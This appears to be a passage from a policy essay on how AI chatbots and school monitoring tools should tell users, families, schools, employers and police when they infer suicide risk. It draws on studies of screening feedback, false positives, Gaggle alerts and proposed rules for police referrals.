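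Offering help without saying what the system inferred sounds the most tactful, but it gives people no opening to correct a mistake. Most can still guess the reason when a helpline number appears straight after one bleak sentence. The offer may also achieve little. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of those whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help, 98% thought it should do so. Yet people who got this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. Suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer were associated with roughly double the odds of contacting someone they trusted, although chatbots may simply suggest friends to people who mention having some.

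Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) that when a chatbot detects signs of a crisis, it should ask about the risk directly and respond in proportion to it. They worry that a teenager who opens up for the first time and gets a standard helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. Their paper is an opinion piece, and several of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, or work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

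Asking the person directly also produces evidence, especially if they say yes. Suppose the chatbot in the running example asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, and they all answer. If 60% of those at risk say yes, and so do 2% of those who are fine (a novelist answering in character, for instance), 1,010 people will say yes, and 80% of them will be at risk. Of the 10,325 who say no, 5.2% will be at risk, which is slightly above the 5% at which some people would still want an alert.

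Telling someone that software has flagged her as possibly suicidal is different from asking her whether she is suicidal, so evidence that asking is safe doesn't show that telling her is safe. The usual objection to asking is that it might plant the idea, but OpenAI tells trusted contacts that, according to research, it doesn't.

### OpenAI's reply to a frightened user

In October 2025, OpenAI published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond to delusional beliefs. The user writes that a vessel hovered above his house, that planes are targeting him, and that "they" are stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. In the example reply, ChatGPT acknowledges that he is scared and then contradicts him: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It gives him steps for calming down and says such experiences "can be a sign your brain is overloaded". It suggests a mental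 health professional, a friend or a doctor, gives the number of the American crisis line, and asks what frightens him most.

The reply describes what he reported and offers help, but it never uses the word "psychosis". This is reasonable as a general policy. Only 6% of the invented system's flags for psychosis or mania would be right, so a chatbot that named the condition to everyone it flagged would nearly always be wrong. This user's message is much stronger evidence than an average flag, but a chatbot still can't rule out drugs, a fever or fiction.

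The reply is mostly certain about aircraft and tentative about him, as it should be. But it also tells him that feeling targeted doesn't mean he is "crazy" and that it means he is stressed and paying close attention, which is a reassuring diagnosis. The belief that someone is inserting thoughts into one's mind is a classic symptom of psychosis, and a man who has just read that the cause is stress has a reason to put off seeing a doctor. ChatGPT makes this worse by recommending a doctor only "if these thoughts keep scaring you". A better reply would be "I can't tell what is causing this, but a doctor can help find out. Please try to see one today." It would also ask whether he is safe and whether he plans to do anything about the people he thinks are targeting him.

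### The notice before an alert

Trusted Contact is the most explicit, and the user sees the notice before a reviewer reads the conversation. This order protects privacy, but many more people get a mistaken notice. In the running example, 9,985 people who are fine would see one every week. If the company sent the notice after review, only 999 of them would, but reviewers would have read the chats of the other 8,986 without telling them.

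Someone who has set up Trusted Contact agreed to this in advance, so the notice shouldn't come as a complete surprise. The same notice would be far more alarming to a person who didn't know that software was looking for signs of suicide.

### A trial of automated feedback

Depression screening provides the best evidence on what happens when a computer tells people about their mental state. *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)* (Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues, 2024) reports a German trial in which 4,878 people answered nine questions online about their symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,178 who had no diagnosis and scored at least 10 out of 27, the usual threshold for possible depression, to three groups. The first group got no feedback. The second read that they had significant symptoms and should see a professional, along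 with general information about depression. The third got a version tailored to their answers, which listed the symptoms they had reported.

Six months later, symptoms had fallen by 3.4 points in the group without feedback, 3.5 points with the standard message and 3.7 points with the tailored one. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Feedback also did not lead more people to seek help or start treatment.

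One likely reason is that the feedback told them little they didn't know. In *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025), 87% of participants already thought that they were or might be depressed. Similarly, someone with suicidal thoughts usually knows she has them, so a chatbot message that only tells her this can help only by making the next step easier.

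Sikorski and colleagues went back to the same trial to look for harm. Interviewers had reached 820 participants by phone, and 37% of them did not meet the criteria for major depression, so the form had been wrong about more than a third. Even so, feedback did not measurably increase wrong diagnoses, unnecessary treatment or depression, and the people whom the form had misjudged reacted no worse than the rest. But there was one worrying result. The table shows the share of each group whose suicidal thoughts had become more frequent since the start:

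| | After one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Tailored feedback | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Standard feedback | 12.3% | 10.5% |

At one month, the rate with standard feedback was almost twice the rate without feedback. If feedback caused the difference, it made suicidal thoughts more frequent in about 1 in 17 people who read the standard message.

There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Sikorski and colleagues made 16 comparisons between feedback and no feedback and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If feedback had no effect on anything, 16 independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 15% of the time. The measure was a single question with four possible answers, and a change of one step counted as worse. The difference had mostly disappeared by six months, and it was no longer statistically significant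 when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had got worse.

A company still shouldn't ignore the result, because the same trial found no offsetting benefit. In the threshold formula, B was close to zero for this kind of message, so even a small H would make sending it a mistake.

The trial is only weak evidence that a tailored message is better than a general one. The tailored message looked safer at one month, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and by six months the tailored group was doing slightly worse.

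It also can't show whether saying nothing about suicide is safer. In every group, participants answered a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, and those who reported having them on more than half the days saw a page urging them to get help. Participants had also volunteered to fill in a form and knew that some of them would get feedback, whereas a chatbot user asking for help with an essay hasn't agreed to anything similar.

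### How a label changes what people think they feel

People may also adjust their idea of how they feel to match what a machine tells them. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, gave 64 people readings from a sensor that measures skin conductance, which changes with sweating. The system presented the readings to some as a measure of how "alert and engaged" they were, to others as a measure of how "stressed" they were, and to the rest without an interpretation. The label significantly changed the emotions people thought they had. Participants described testing the system but deferred to it anyway, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed it had special access to their emotions.

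Memory can shift in the same way. Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, gave American adults a fake genetic test and told a randomly chosen group that their genes made them prone to depression. They then asked everyone about their symptoms over the previous two weeks, which the result could not have affected. Those told they had the risky genes generally remembered more symptoms.

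*Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025) reports average symptom scores of 13.9 for people with the bad result and 11.1 for people with the good one. Participants who thought they were prone to high blood pressure also remembered fewer depressive symptoms than those who thought they were prone to depression, so bad news alone doesn't explain the difference. An educational video about genes and depression did not remove it.

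Such a video did help with another problem. In Lebowitz and Ahn's *Blue Genes?* (2018), people with depressive symptoms felt less able to cope with their symptoms after a fake test result showed a genetic risk of depression. A short lesson explaining that genes alone don't determine whether someone becomes depressed fully reversed this effect.

A chatbot should therefore ask about a person's symptoms before telling them what it inferred. If it writes "you seem depressed" and then asks how the past two weeks have been, the answer may partly reflect the label, and the company could mistake that answer for independent confirmation. Kaya and colleagues similarly advise clinicians to record what patients remember of their symptoms before giving them a genetic result. A system that alerts parents may also need to ask them what they remember first. *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity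 of depressive symptoms* (Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz, 2020) reports experiments in which people read about a mildly depressed character and were more likely to remember the symptoms as severe if they had learned that the character had a genetic risk.

These effects may not extend to the body's stress response. Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (*Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, 2026) falsely told some of 76 healthy volunteers that they were genetically sensitive to stress, then put them all through a mock job interview. Those given this feedback were more worried and restless than the others, but their stress hormones and heart rates did not differ significantly.

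Real results have also done less harm than the fake ones. Berns, Dhamija and colleagues (2025), in *Viewing direct-to-consumer genetic test results for depression risk is psychologically well tolerated*, followed customers of the testing company 23andMe who had a raised genetic risk of depression. Symptoms changed by practically the same amount in the 361 who looked at their result and the 556 who didn't. But these people chose whether to look, and those who would have been most upset by the result may have chosen not to. In an earlier study that Kaya and colleagues describe, 92% of people who received their result were glad to have it, but only 66% had asked for it. A company could offer users a similar choice, such as a setting that controls whether the chatbot mentions signs of depression.

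A chatbot also has an advantage over a genetic test because it describes one evening's messages, whereas a person's genes don't change. It can say "You sounded very low tonight", which leaves more room for the person to feel different tomorrow than "you may have depression" does.

### After a false positive

Doctors have much more experience of alarming healthy people by mistake, especially in breast cancer screening. *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway* cites several reviews that found that, in the first three months, women with a false positive were more distressed than women with a normal result. The longer-term effects are disputed.

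Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* notes that European studies measured worries specific to breast cancer screening and found lasting effects, while an American study measured general anxiety and found only a brief rise. Both results can be right, because a woman can be calm in general and still dread the next scan. One British review found that the screening-specific distress lasted up to three years. Other kinds of screening may cause less distress. *The half-painted picture* describes a lung cancer study of 2,812 people in which, one month and six months later, those with false positives were no more anxious than those with negative results.

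Correcting a false alarm quickly may matter less than one would expect. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, followed 272 Danish women with false-positive mammograms for three years. Their distress fell with time, and women who had waited months for the all-clear were not significantly worse off than those who got it at their first follow-up visit. However, the women were split into four groups, which were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

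The figures on whether women come back are more relevant to chatbots. I.M. Matters' *False-positive mammograms linked with reduced uptake of future screening* (2024) summarises a study of 3.5 million mammograms from about a million women, in which 9.8% of the mammograms were false positives. The return rates appear in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*:

| Result | Share who returned for screening |
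|---|---|
| Correctly negative | 77% |
| False positive, with a biopsy recommended | 67% |
| False positive, with an early repeat scan recommended | 61% |
| Two false positives in a row | 56% |

The same review mentions another population in which a false positive lowered the return rate by only about 3%, so the effect varies a lot. But in that population, the women who didn't return after a false positive had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screening rounds. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *False Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* urges women to continue screening after a false positive because their later risk of breast cancer is higher. False alarms therefore drive away some of the women who have the most to gain from another scan.

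Someone whom a chatbot wrongly identifies as suicidal is more likely to feel misjudged or watched than to spend weeks wondering whether she is suicidal. She can also withdraw far more easily than a woman who has to skip an appointment, because she only has to leave out a sentence. If she becomes suicidal a year later, she may remember the notice and not tell the chatbot. A company that measures only how upset users are after a mistaken notice would miss this.

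### What people closer to danger want

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who discloses thoughts of suicide and partly wants to act on them. Three of the responses kept the conversation going or adapted to the person, and three gave crisis resources or passed the person to a human. Each participant received a score between −3, which meant they ranked all three resource or handover responses in the bottom three places, and +3, which meant they ranked them in the top three.

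The average score for being referred, which combines being given helpline numbers with human contact, was +1.30 among participants who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. This last group was therefore close to neutral on average. The survey did not ask about alerts to a friend or parent. In the whole sample, 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25% ranked it last.

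People's reasons for confiding in a chatbot help explain the reluctance. The most common, chosen by 62%, was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person, which is what an alert to a sister would do. Another 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that if they were admitted to hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. The message "We may contact someone who can help" would frighten this person, but a list of exactly who would be told, and what they would be told, might not.

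Participants also rated seven qualities they might want in a chatbot's emotional support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations ranked first, with 88% calling it very or extremely important. Openness about the limits of privacy ranked second, and warmth ranked last, although its average rating was still high. They were describing what they would want, mostly outside a crisis, but based on these answers, companies have little reason to use soothing language to hide the possibility of an alert.

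### Whether to tell the subject first

The best argument for telling the subject before anyone else is that she can correct the company's mistakes. She can explain that what she wrote was fiction, or that she is now afraid of the person she named as her contact last year. She can also call her sister herself, which may go better than her sister getting a message from the company.

The harm from secrecy also grows over time. If the company doesn't tell a user that it alerted her sister, and the sister calls to ask whether she is suicidal, the user will work out what happened, and so will everyone she tells. They will all then have a reason not to tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, whether or not they are ever at risk.

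But a notice arrives when she can still close the app. Suppose that 20% of the 1,350 people at risk whom the example system flags respond to a notice by never mentioning suicide to the chatbot again. The company would no longer be able to detect the risk in 270 people, nearly twice the 150 its classifier misses. The 20% is invented, but a company could estimate the real figure by withholding the notice from a random sample of people whose flags fall just below its alert threshold, then comparing what they type over the following months with what the notified people just below the threshold type.

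For most adults, the balance favours telling them, first when they set up the feature and again before an alert. A notice could read:

> You wrote that you can't do this any more and that your family would be better off without you. We may have misunderstood, so we'd like to ask you directly. Are you thinking about killing yourself? You chose your sister Maria as your trusted contact. A trained reviewer will now read this conversation. If they are worried about your safety, we'll send Maria a short message asking her to check on you. We won't show her what you wrote. If you'd rather call her yourself, we can help you work out what to say.

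In the notice, the company quotes her words so she can see what it is reacting to, and asks her a question instead of labeling her. It also tells her that Maria is the only person who may hear about this and what Maria won't see, which should help someone who fears an ambulance is coming. If the company sometimes calls the emergency services, it has to say that too, even though some people will then stop typing.

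The notice leaves out the 12% figure because the recipient knows better than the company does whether she is suicidal. Adding "most people who see this message are fine" would make a mistaken notice less insulting, but it could suggest to someone in danger that she is making a fuss.

A notice like this could badly backfire with the man in OpenAI's example. He believes that unseen watchers are monitoring him, and the chatbot would truthfully tell him that software has flagged his messages and a stranger is about to read them. He should learn about the monitoring when he opens the account or names a contact, while he is well enough to agree to it. During the episode, the chatbot should answer honestly if he asks who can see the conversation, and otherwise focus on getting him to someone he already trusts.

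Telling the subject first is also a poor rule when the delay or the warning could lead to a death. Someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance first, and someone planning to hurt another person could use the notice to act sooner. A company can still tell the subject afterwards what it sent, to whom and why.

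## Telling families, schools, employers and police

People pass alerts on. A mother who hears that her daughter may be suicidal might phone the school, and a counsellor there might phone the police. Each person in the chain usually knows less about the evidence than the one before, and the last person can do the most harm by mistake.

### How doubt gets lost

Suppose the company in the running example sends Anna's mother the message drafted earlier, which puts the chance that Anna is at risk at about 55%. Her mother tells the school counsellor, "I got a message that Anna is suicidal." The counsellor writes "suicidal, per mother" in Anna's file and asks the police to check on her. The dispatcher types "suicidal female, 15". Nobody has lied or learned anything new about Anna, so the chance that she is at risk is still about 55%, but the officers at her door have been told as fact that she is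 suicidal.

People drop words like "may" first because a sentence still makes sense without them, as reporters did with "potential" in OpenAI's statistic. They can also drop the source. "Per mother" makes it look as if Anna's mother noticed something herself. If the dispatcher then hears from the mother, he may think that two people became worried independently. If he assumes the second report is five times as likely when a girl is at risk as when she isn't, he will put the chance that Anna is at risk at 86%, although both reports come from one alert.

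The date matters too, because a teacher may read "suicidal" in the file two years after the Tuesday evening the alert was about. If Anna shows her mother the short story she was writing, that ends the alarm at home, but it doesn't change the file or the dispatcher's note.

A company could reduce these errors by including a short statement for recipients to copy: "On Tuesday at 9.40 p.m., someone using Anna's account typed messages about wanting to die. About 55 of every 100 people we send this message about are at risk, and we don't know whether anyone has spoken to her." If that is too long for a dispatcher, the last clause is the most useful, because talking to Anna is the quickest way to find out more. The company could add a reference number so that anyone who reads the statement later can check whether the family has reported a false alarm. It is not known whether frightened people would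 copy the statement instead of paraphrasing it, but this would be inexpensive to test.

It also helps to ask the person before telling anyone else. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that asks a student whether it has understood the danger correctly. If she confirms a severe problem, it asks standard questions about how serious it is, and staff receive the worrying message along with her answers. If she says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. "She said she is thinking of hurting herself" is much less likely to change meaning when people repeat it than "she may be at risk", because it has no "may" for them to leave out.

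### Monitoring in schools

American schools have far more experience with such alerts than chatbot companies do. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring software to schools. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and ten used AI to flag student activity. Only six mentioned a team of human reviewers. Two offered to respond to crises with their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

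Gaggle, one of the largest of these companies, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how it works. An algorithm scans what students write and search for on school laptops and accounts, and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to Gaggle's reviewers. If the reviewers think it might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

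The reporters learned what sets off these alerts partly by accident. When they requested records from the schools in Vancouver, Washington, the district sent them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that anyone could open without a password. Gaggle had left off the passwords so that staff could read alerts quickly on their phones at night. The software had flagged over 1,000 documents for references to suicide and almost 800 because they seemed to threaten violence. Many were serious, but some were not, such as an essay on consent and a silly chat between friends.

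Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, collected figures from two more districts. Together, the two investigations give these local counts:

| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | Some led to help, many were false alarms |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Nearly 1,000, including 281 for suicide | No figures |
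| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | School officials dismissed almost two-thirds |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

The Lawrence figure comes closest to a positive predictive value. Slightly more than a third of the alerts there concerned what officials considered a real issue, even though Gaggle says its staff check alerts before sending them. Homework caused more than 200 false alarms. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". But the Lawrence figure covers every kind of alert, including suspected nudity, so the share of real issues could be higher or lower among suicide alerts. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alarms, and nobody has reported whether it now misses more real issues.

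In Polk County, about one alert in seven ended with a child in hospital under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities require a mental health examination against someone's will. That share doesn't show how many alerts were right, because some of the 72 children may have been in no danger and some of the others may have needed help. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging. The threshold formula should therefore count a mistaken examination as a far greater harm than an awkward talk with a counsellor.

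The districts' totals shouldn't be compared with one another. The figure for Vancouver, Washington, amounts to about 100 students per 1,000 each year, and the figure for Polk County, Florida, to little more than one alert per 1,000. This roughly 80-fold gap doesn't reliably measure a difference in how troubled the teenagers are, because districts can choose different settings, and Polk County's number comes from officers in the school safety programme, who may see only the most serious alerts.

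Some alerts did lead to help. A counsellor in Vancouver who gets three or four a month told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that the software is good at catching suicide and self-harm. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been trafficked typed messages knowing that staff would read them. The former superintendent said this was the student's way of asking for help. These accounts show that alerts can reach children whom adults would otherwise have missed. But they come from people who chose or use the software, and they don't show how many of those children would have found help anyway.

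The worst outcome in the reporting followed an alert that accurately flagged a student's words. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the remark, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the system, which is meant to catch problems before they become police matters.

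A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under such a rule, a school must report a threat whether the chance of an attack is 50% or one in a million. A carefully hedged alert would probably not have helped this girl, because the adults who read it had little discretion to act on the doubt.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, is the main independent assessment. Bryan and Lurye quote its finding of only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, the parents, advocates and school staff whom RAND interviewed worried about student data and the lack of research on accuracy. K-12 Dive adds that the report still concluded the software could be useful. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of its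 authors, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, about as much as one extra counsellor. A fair trial would compare the software with an extra counsellor as well as with doing nothing.

Schools can also limit what happens after an alert. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* describes a hypothetical tool that predicts suicidal thoughts among high school students. Counsellors can see which factors raised a student's score and can override it. The school must not enter the result in the student's official record, use it for discipline or report it to outsiders. These limits would have stopped the chain of events in Anna's case at the first note, but they need an exception for a child in immediate danger.

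### Families

Parents are the obvious people to tell about a child because they are usually nearby and care the most, but some homes are unsafe. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board stopped using the software in 2023. In Vancouver, reporters saw documents that had potentially outed at least six students to school officials. One gay teenager had written about homophobic parents in an online diary.

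In the threshold formula, an unsafe home raises H, the harm of a false alarm, and lowers B, the benefit of a correct alert. If a false alarm normally does 1 unit of harm and a correct alert does 20 units of good, the threshold is about 5%. If a girl's father hits her, a false alarm to him might do 20 units of harm and a correct alert only 5 units of good, so the threshold is 80%. If telling him would do harm even when she is suicidal, no probability is high enough, and the company has to tell somebody else.

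These homes are probably overrepresented among alerts. LGBTQ+ students are more likely than their classmates to have suicidal thoughts, as Bryan and Lurye point out, and so are children whose parents abuse them. A company that assumes a child's family is typical will therefore be wrong most often about the children its alerts are mainly meant to help.

Schools have an advantage because someone who may know the family can decide whether to contact the parents immediately. Vancouver does so in about half of cases, according to the counsellor. A company that has only a linked parent's email address has nobody like that to decide. It could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt, when they link their accounts, and have reviewers check the chat for any sign that the teenager is afraid of the parent. If they find one, they could alert that adult, or a child protection service if there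 is nobody else.

A teenager might falsely describe their father as cruel to keep an alert from reaching him, but another adult would still hear about the danger. The larger problem is that some children are afraid at home and never mention it in a chat. Meta or OpenAI can't detect that fear, so even a well-designed system will sometimes alert the wrong parent. This is one more reason for an alert not to say why the child was upset.

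### Contacts chosen in advance

Letting adults name a trusted contact solves much of this problem, because they know who is safe to tell. They also agree to the alert in advance, when they can think about it. The students in Durham had no such choice. A teacher had promised that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, and one student was "blindsided" when Gaggle alerted school officials to what they had written. A former student said the teacher didn't know either that the school was trying out the software. In Owasso, Tim Reiland asked whether his daughter could use her own laptop instead of a monitored one, and the district refused.

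RAND recommends that districts ask their communities for feedback and tell families and students about the monitoring. Doing so is better than secrecy, but a student who has to use a monitored laptop for her homework hasn't consented.

Consent to share information with one person also doesn't extend to anyone else. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, information should be shared in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from. Whether it is depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. If any of these changes, the sharing needs a separate justification. A woman who agreed that her sister Maria could hear about a crisis has not agreed that Maria may tell their parents or the woman's boss. The company could include this request in the invitation: "Please don't tell anyone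 else unless you need their help to keep her safe."

Consent can also become outdated, because a user may fall out with her chosen contact within months. A company could ask users every six months whether the contact is still right, which would cost it almost nothing.

### Employers

Alerts to employers are the hardest to justify. A manager can move someone to worse work or find a reason to dismiss her, and a friend or doctor could almost always help her more. In a company with 1,000 staff, a classifier as good as the one in the running example would flag about 11 people, of whom 10 would be fine.

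Software that reads faces or voices has a more basic weakness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. People scowl when they are angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. A system could therefore identify every scowl and still often be wrong about who is angry. Similarly, a system can correctly identify a message about suicide when the person who wrote it isn't suicidal.

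Since 2 February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. Article 5 of its AI Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission gave the exception a narrow reading, under which employers could not use it to justify software that monitors staff for burnout or depression. The Act doesn't count tiredness or pain as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover a system that detects drowsiness in pilots.

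The ban doesn't cover many of the alerts discussed here. Under the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts, it applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, and not to those inferred from the words someone typed. An employer that scanned its staff's chats for signs of despair might therefore escape the ban, though data protection and employment law could still stop it. Software like Gaggle's would also largely fall outside the ban if a European school used it on students' writing.

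If an employer offers staff a chatbot, any alert about an employee's mental state should go to the employee herself, to someone she has chosen or to an occupational health service that keeps it from her manager. The employer may be alerted if her job is one in which a crisis could kill many others, such as flying a plane, but it should arrange for a doctor to assess her rather than act on the alert alone.

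### The case for limiting police referrals

In September 2026, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company told the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts her case with Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI did not call the police. The paper argues that chats with an AI should stay private by default and companies should have to justify every exception.

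They propose eight criteria, based on American rules for doctors, therapists and email providers, and treat some as more important than others:

- The harm must be serious and physical, and a human must judge the case from facts in the conversation. The company must publish which facts decide a case, such as a target, a weapon or a date, and pass on only the information the police need. These conditions have no exceptions.
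- The danger should be imminent and the target identifiable. A company may go ahead without one of these only under a narrow exception it has published in advance, where there is concrete evidence of preparation and a reviewer has confirmed that the person intends to attack and realistically could.
- Cases of self-harm should go to crisis or emergency services instead of the police. The company should tell the user about the referral once the danger is over, and the state should require a judge's approval before prosecuting someone for the chat itself. These are recommendations.

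They argue that the police should be kept out of self-harm cases because suicide is not a crime in most countries and because fear of force leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report hearing from people who have been through a suicidal crisis that emergency intervention can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary psychiatric detention.

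The rule is a sensible default, but it can be hard to apply. A company that learns of an overdose has to call emergency services, and in many places the dispatcher will send the police anyway. To reduce the risk of an armed response, the company should tell the dispatcher that this is a medical emergency and, if the chat supports it, that there is no sign of a weapon or a threat to others.

None of the eight criteria requires a company to tell the police how likely it is to be right, so a company could meet all of them and still send officers a guess that reads like a fact. The rule about sharing as little as possible could make this worse. A short excerpt protects the user's privacy but may leave out, for example, an earlier request for help writing a thriller. A referral should include enough of the conversation to show any innocent explanation, or at least a reviewer's account of that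 explanation.

Cheon and colleagues also checked 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI against their criteria. Only OpenAI limited police referrals to imminent risks to others and stated that humans make the decision. However, its privacy policy allows sharing information with governments to protect property, among other reasons, and the company does not state which document takes priority. None of the six companies disclosed which facts decide a referral or promised to tell users afterwards. The three scorers, who had all co-written the paper, agreed on 41 of 48 judgments. The review covered only published documents, so a company's private rules may be stricter.

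### The case for wider reporting

The main argument for wider reporting comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision by California's Supreme Court. A therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality. Cheon and colleagues describe legal scholar Anat Lior's proposal that courts apply a narrow version of this duty to AI companies, case by case. If a company has read a plan to kill someone, it may be the only one able to warn the victim, and the victim never agreed to be put at risk to protect the user's privacy.

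This argument is strong when a named person is in danger but weaker when the threat is vague, because a therapist has spent hours with the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone, while a reviewer can usually only reread the chat. The probability that the danger is real is therefore likely to be very different for a therapist's warning than for a reviewer's, even when the patient and the user chose the same words.

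Canadians have had the same argument since Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia's premier called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, replied that a low threshold for reporting would expose harmless people to investigations, and that the same reasoning would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would start by making companies publish their reporting standards and the number of referrals. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want Canada to regulate chatbots quickly but warn against relying first on reports to the police. In their full brief, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, they call such reports a last resort that takes effect only when harm is already imminent. They add that OpenAI defended not contacting the police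 partly by pointing to the harm officers could do by arriving unannounced at a young person's door.

A company can act on both concerns by reporting threats to others when a reviewer finds a likely victim or real preparation.

### Whether reporting makes people hide

Critics of reporting often claim that it deters people from talking about suicide or violence. This is plausible, and some direct accounts support it. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. Reiland's daughter Zoe stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

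Larger studies provide less direct evidence. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed American government surveillance in 2013, and that people searched less for terms they thought might attract the government's attention. They acknowledge that this is evidence by analogy. People can easily stop looking up terrorism out of curiosity, but someone in despair at 2 a.m. may need to tell somebody. The finding that patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians for fear of coercion is a closer comparison, but clinicians have the power to detain patients, and a chatbot may not feel like a person with that power. Monitoring can also encourage disclosure, as it did for the student near Seattle who wrote messages for staff to find. The evidence shows that some people hold back, but it gives no estimate of how many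 chatbot users do.

The size of the effect matters because a small one wouldn't defeat the case for alerting friends and parents. In the running example, reviewers approve alerts about 1,215 people at risk. If 10% of the people at risk stopped mentioning suicide, 150 people would lose whatever help the chatbot gave them, but the company would still send alerts about roughly 1,094. Leaving false alarms aside, a conversation with the chatbot would have to do more than seven times as much good as an alert for the loss to outweigh the gain.

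Police referrals are different because they are rare and get a lot of publicity. OpenAI made a little over 200 in three months. In a week, 1.35 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. If news about the referrals led 1 in 5,000 of them to stop confiding in ChatGPT, 270 people would stop. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but a frightened user may not know that. Companies could reduce this effect by stating their rule on police referrals in the chat when someone first mentions suicide.

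A company could also measure the effect of alerts by introducing them in some regions before others and comparing how often people mention suicide. Fewer mentions could mean that fewer people were having suicidal thoughts or that more were hiding them, so the company would also need an anonymous survey.

### What the law requires

US federal law lets companies warn the police but generally doesn't require them to. The Stored Communications Act allows providers to disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, although it is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. O'Daffer and colleagues explain that the federal law on education records lets schools share identifiable student data with monitoring companies that work for them.

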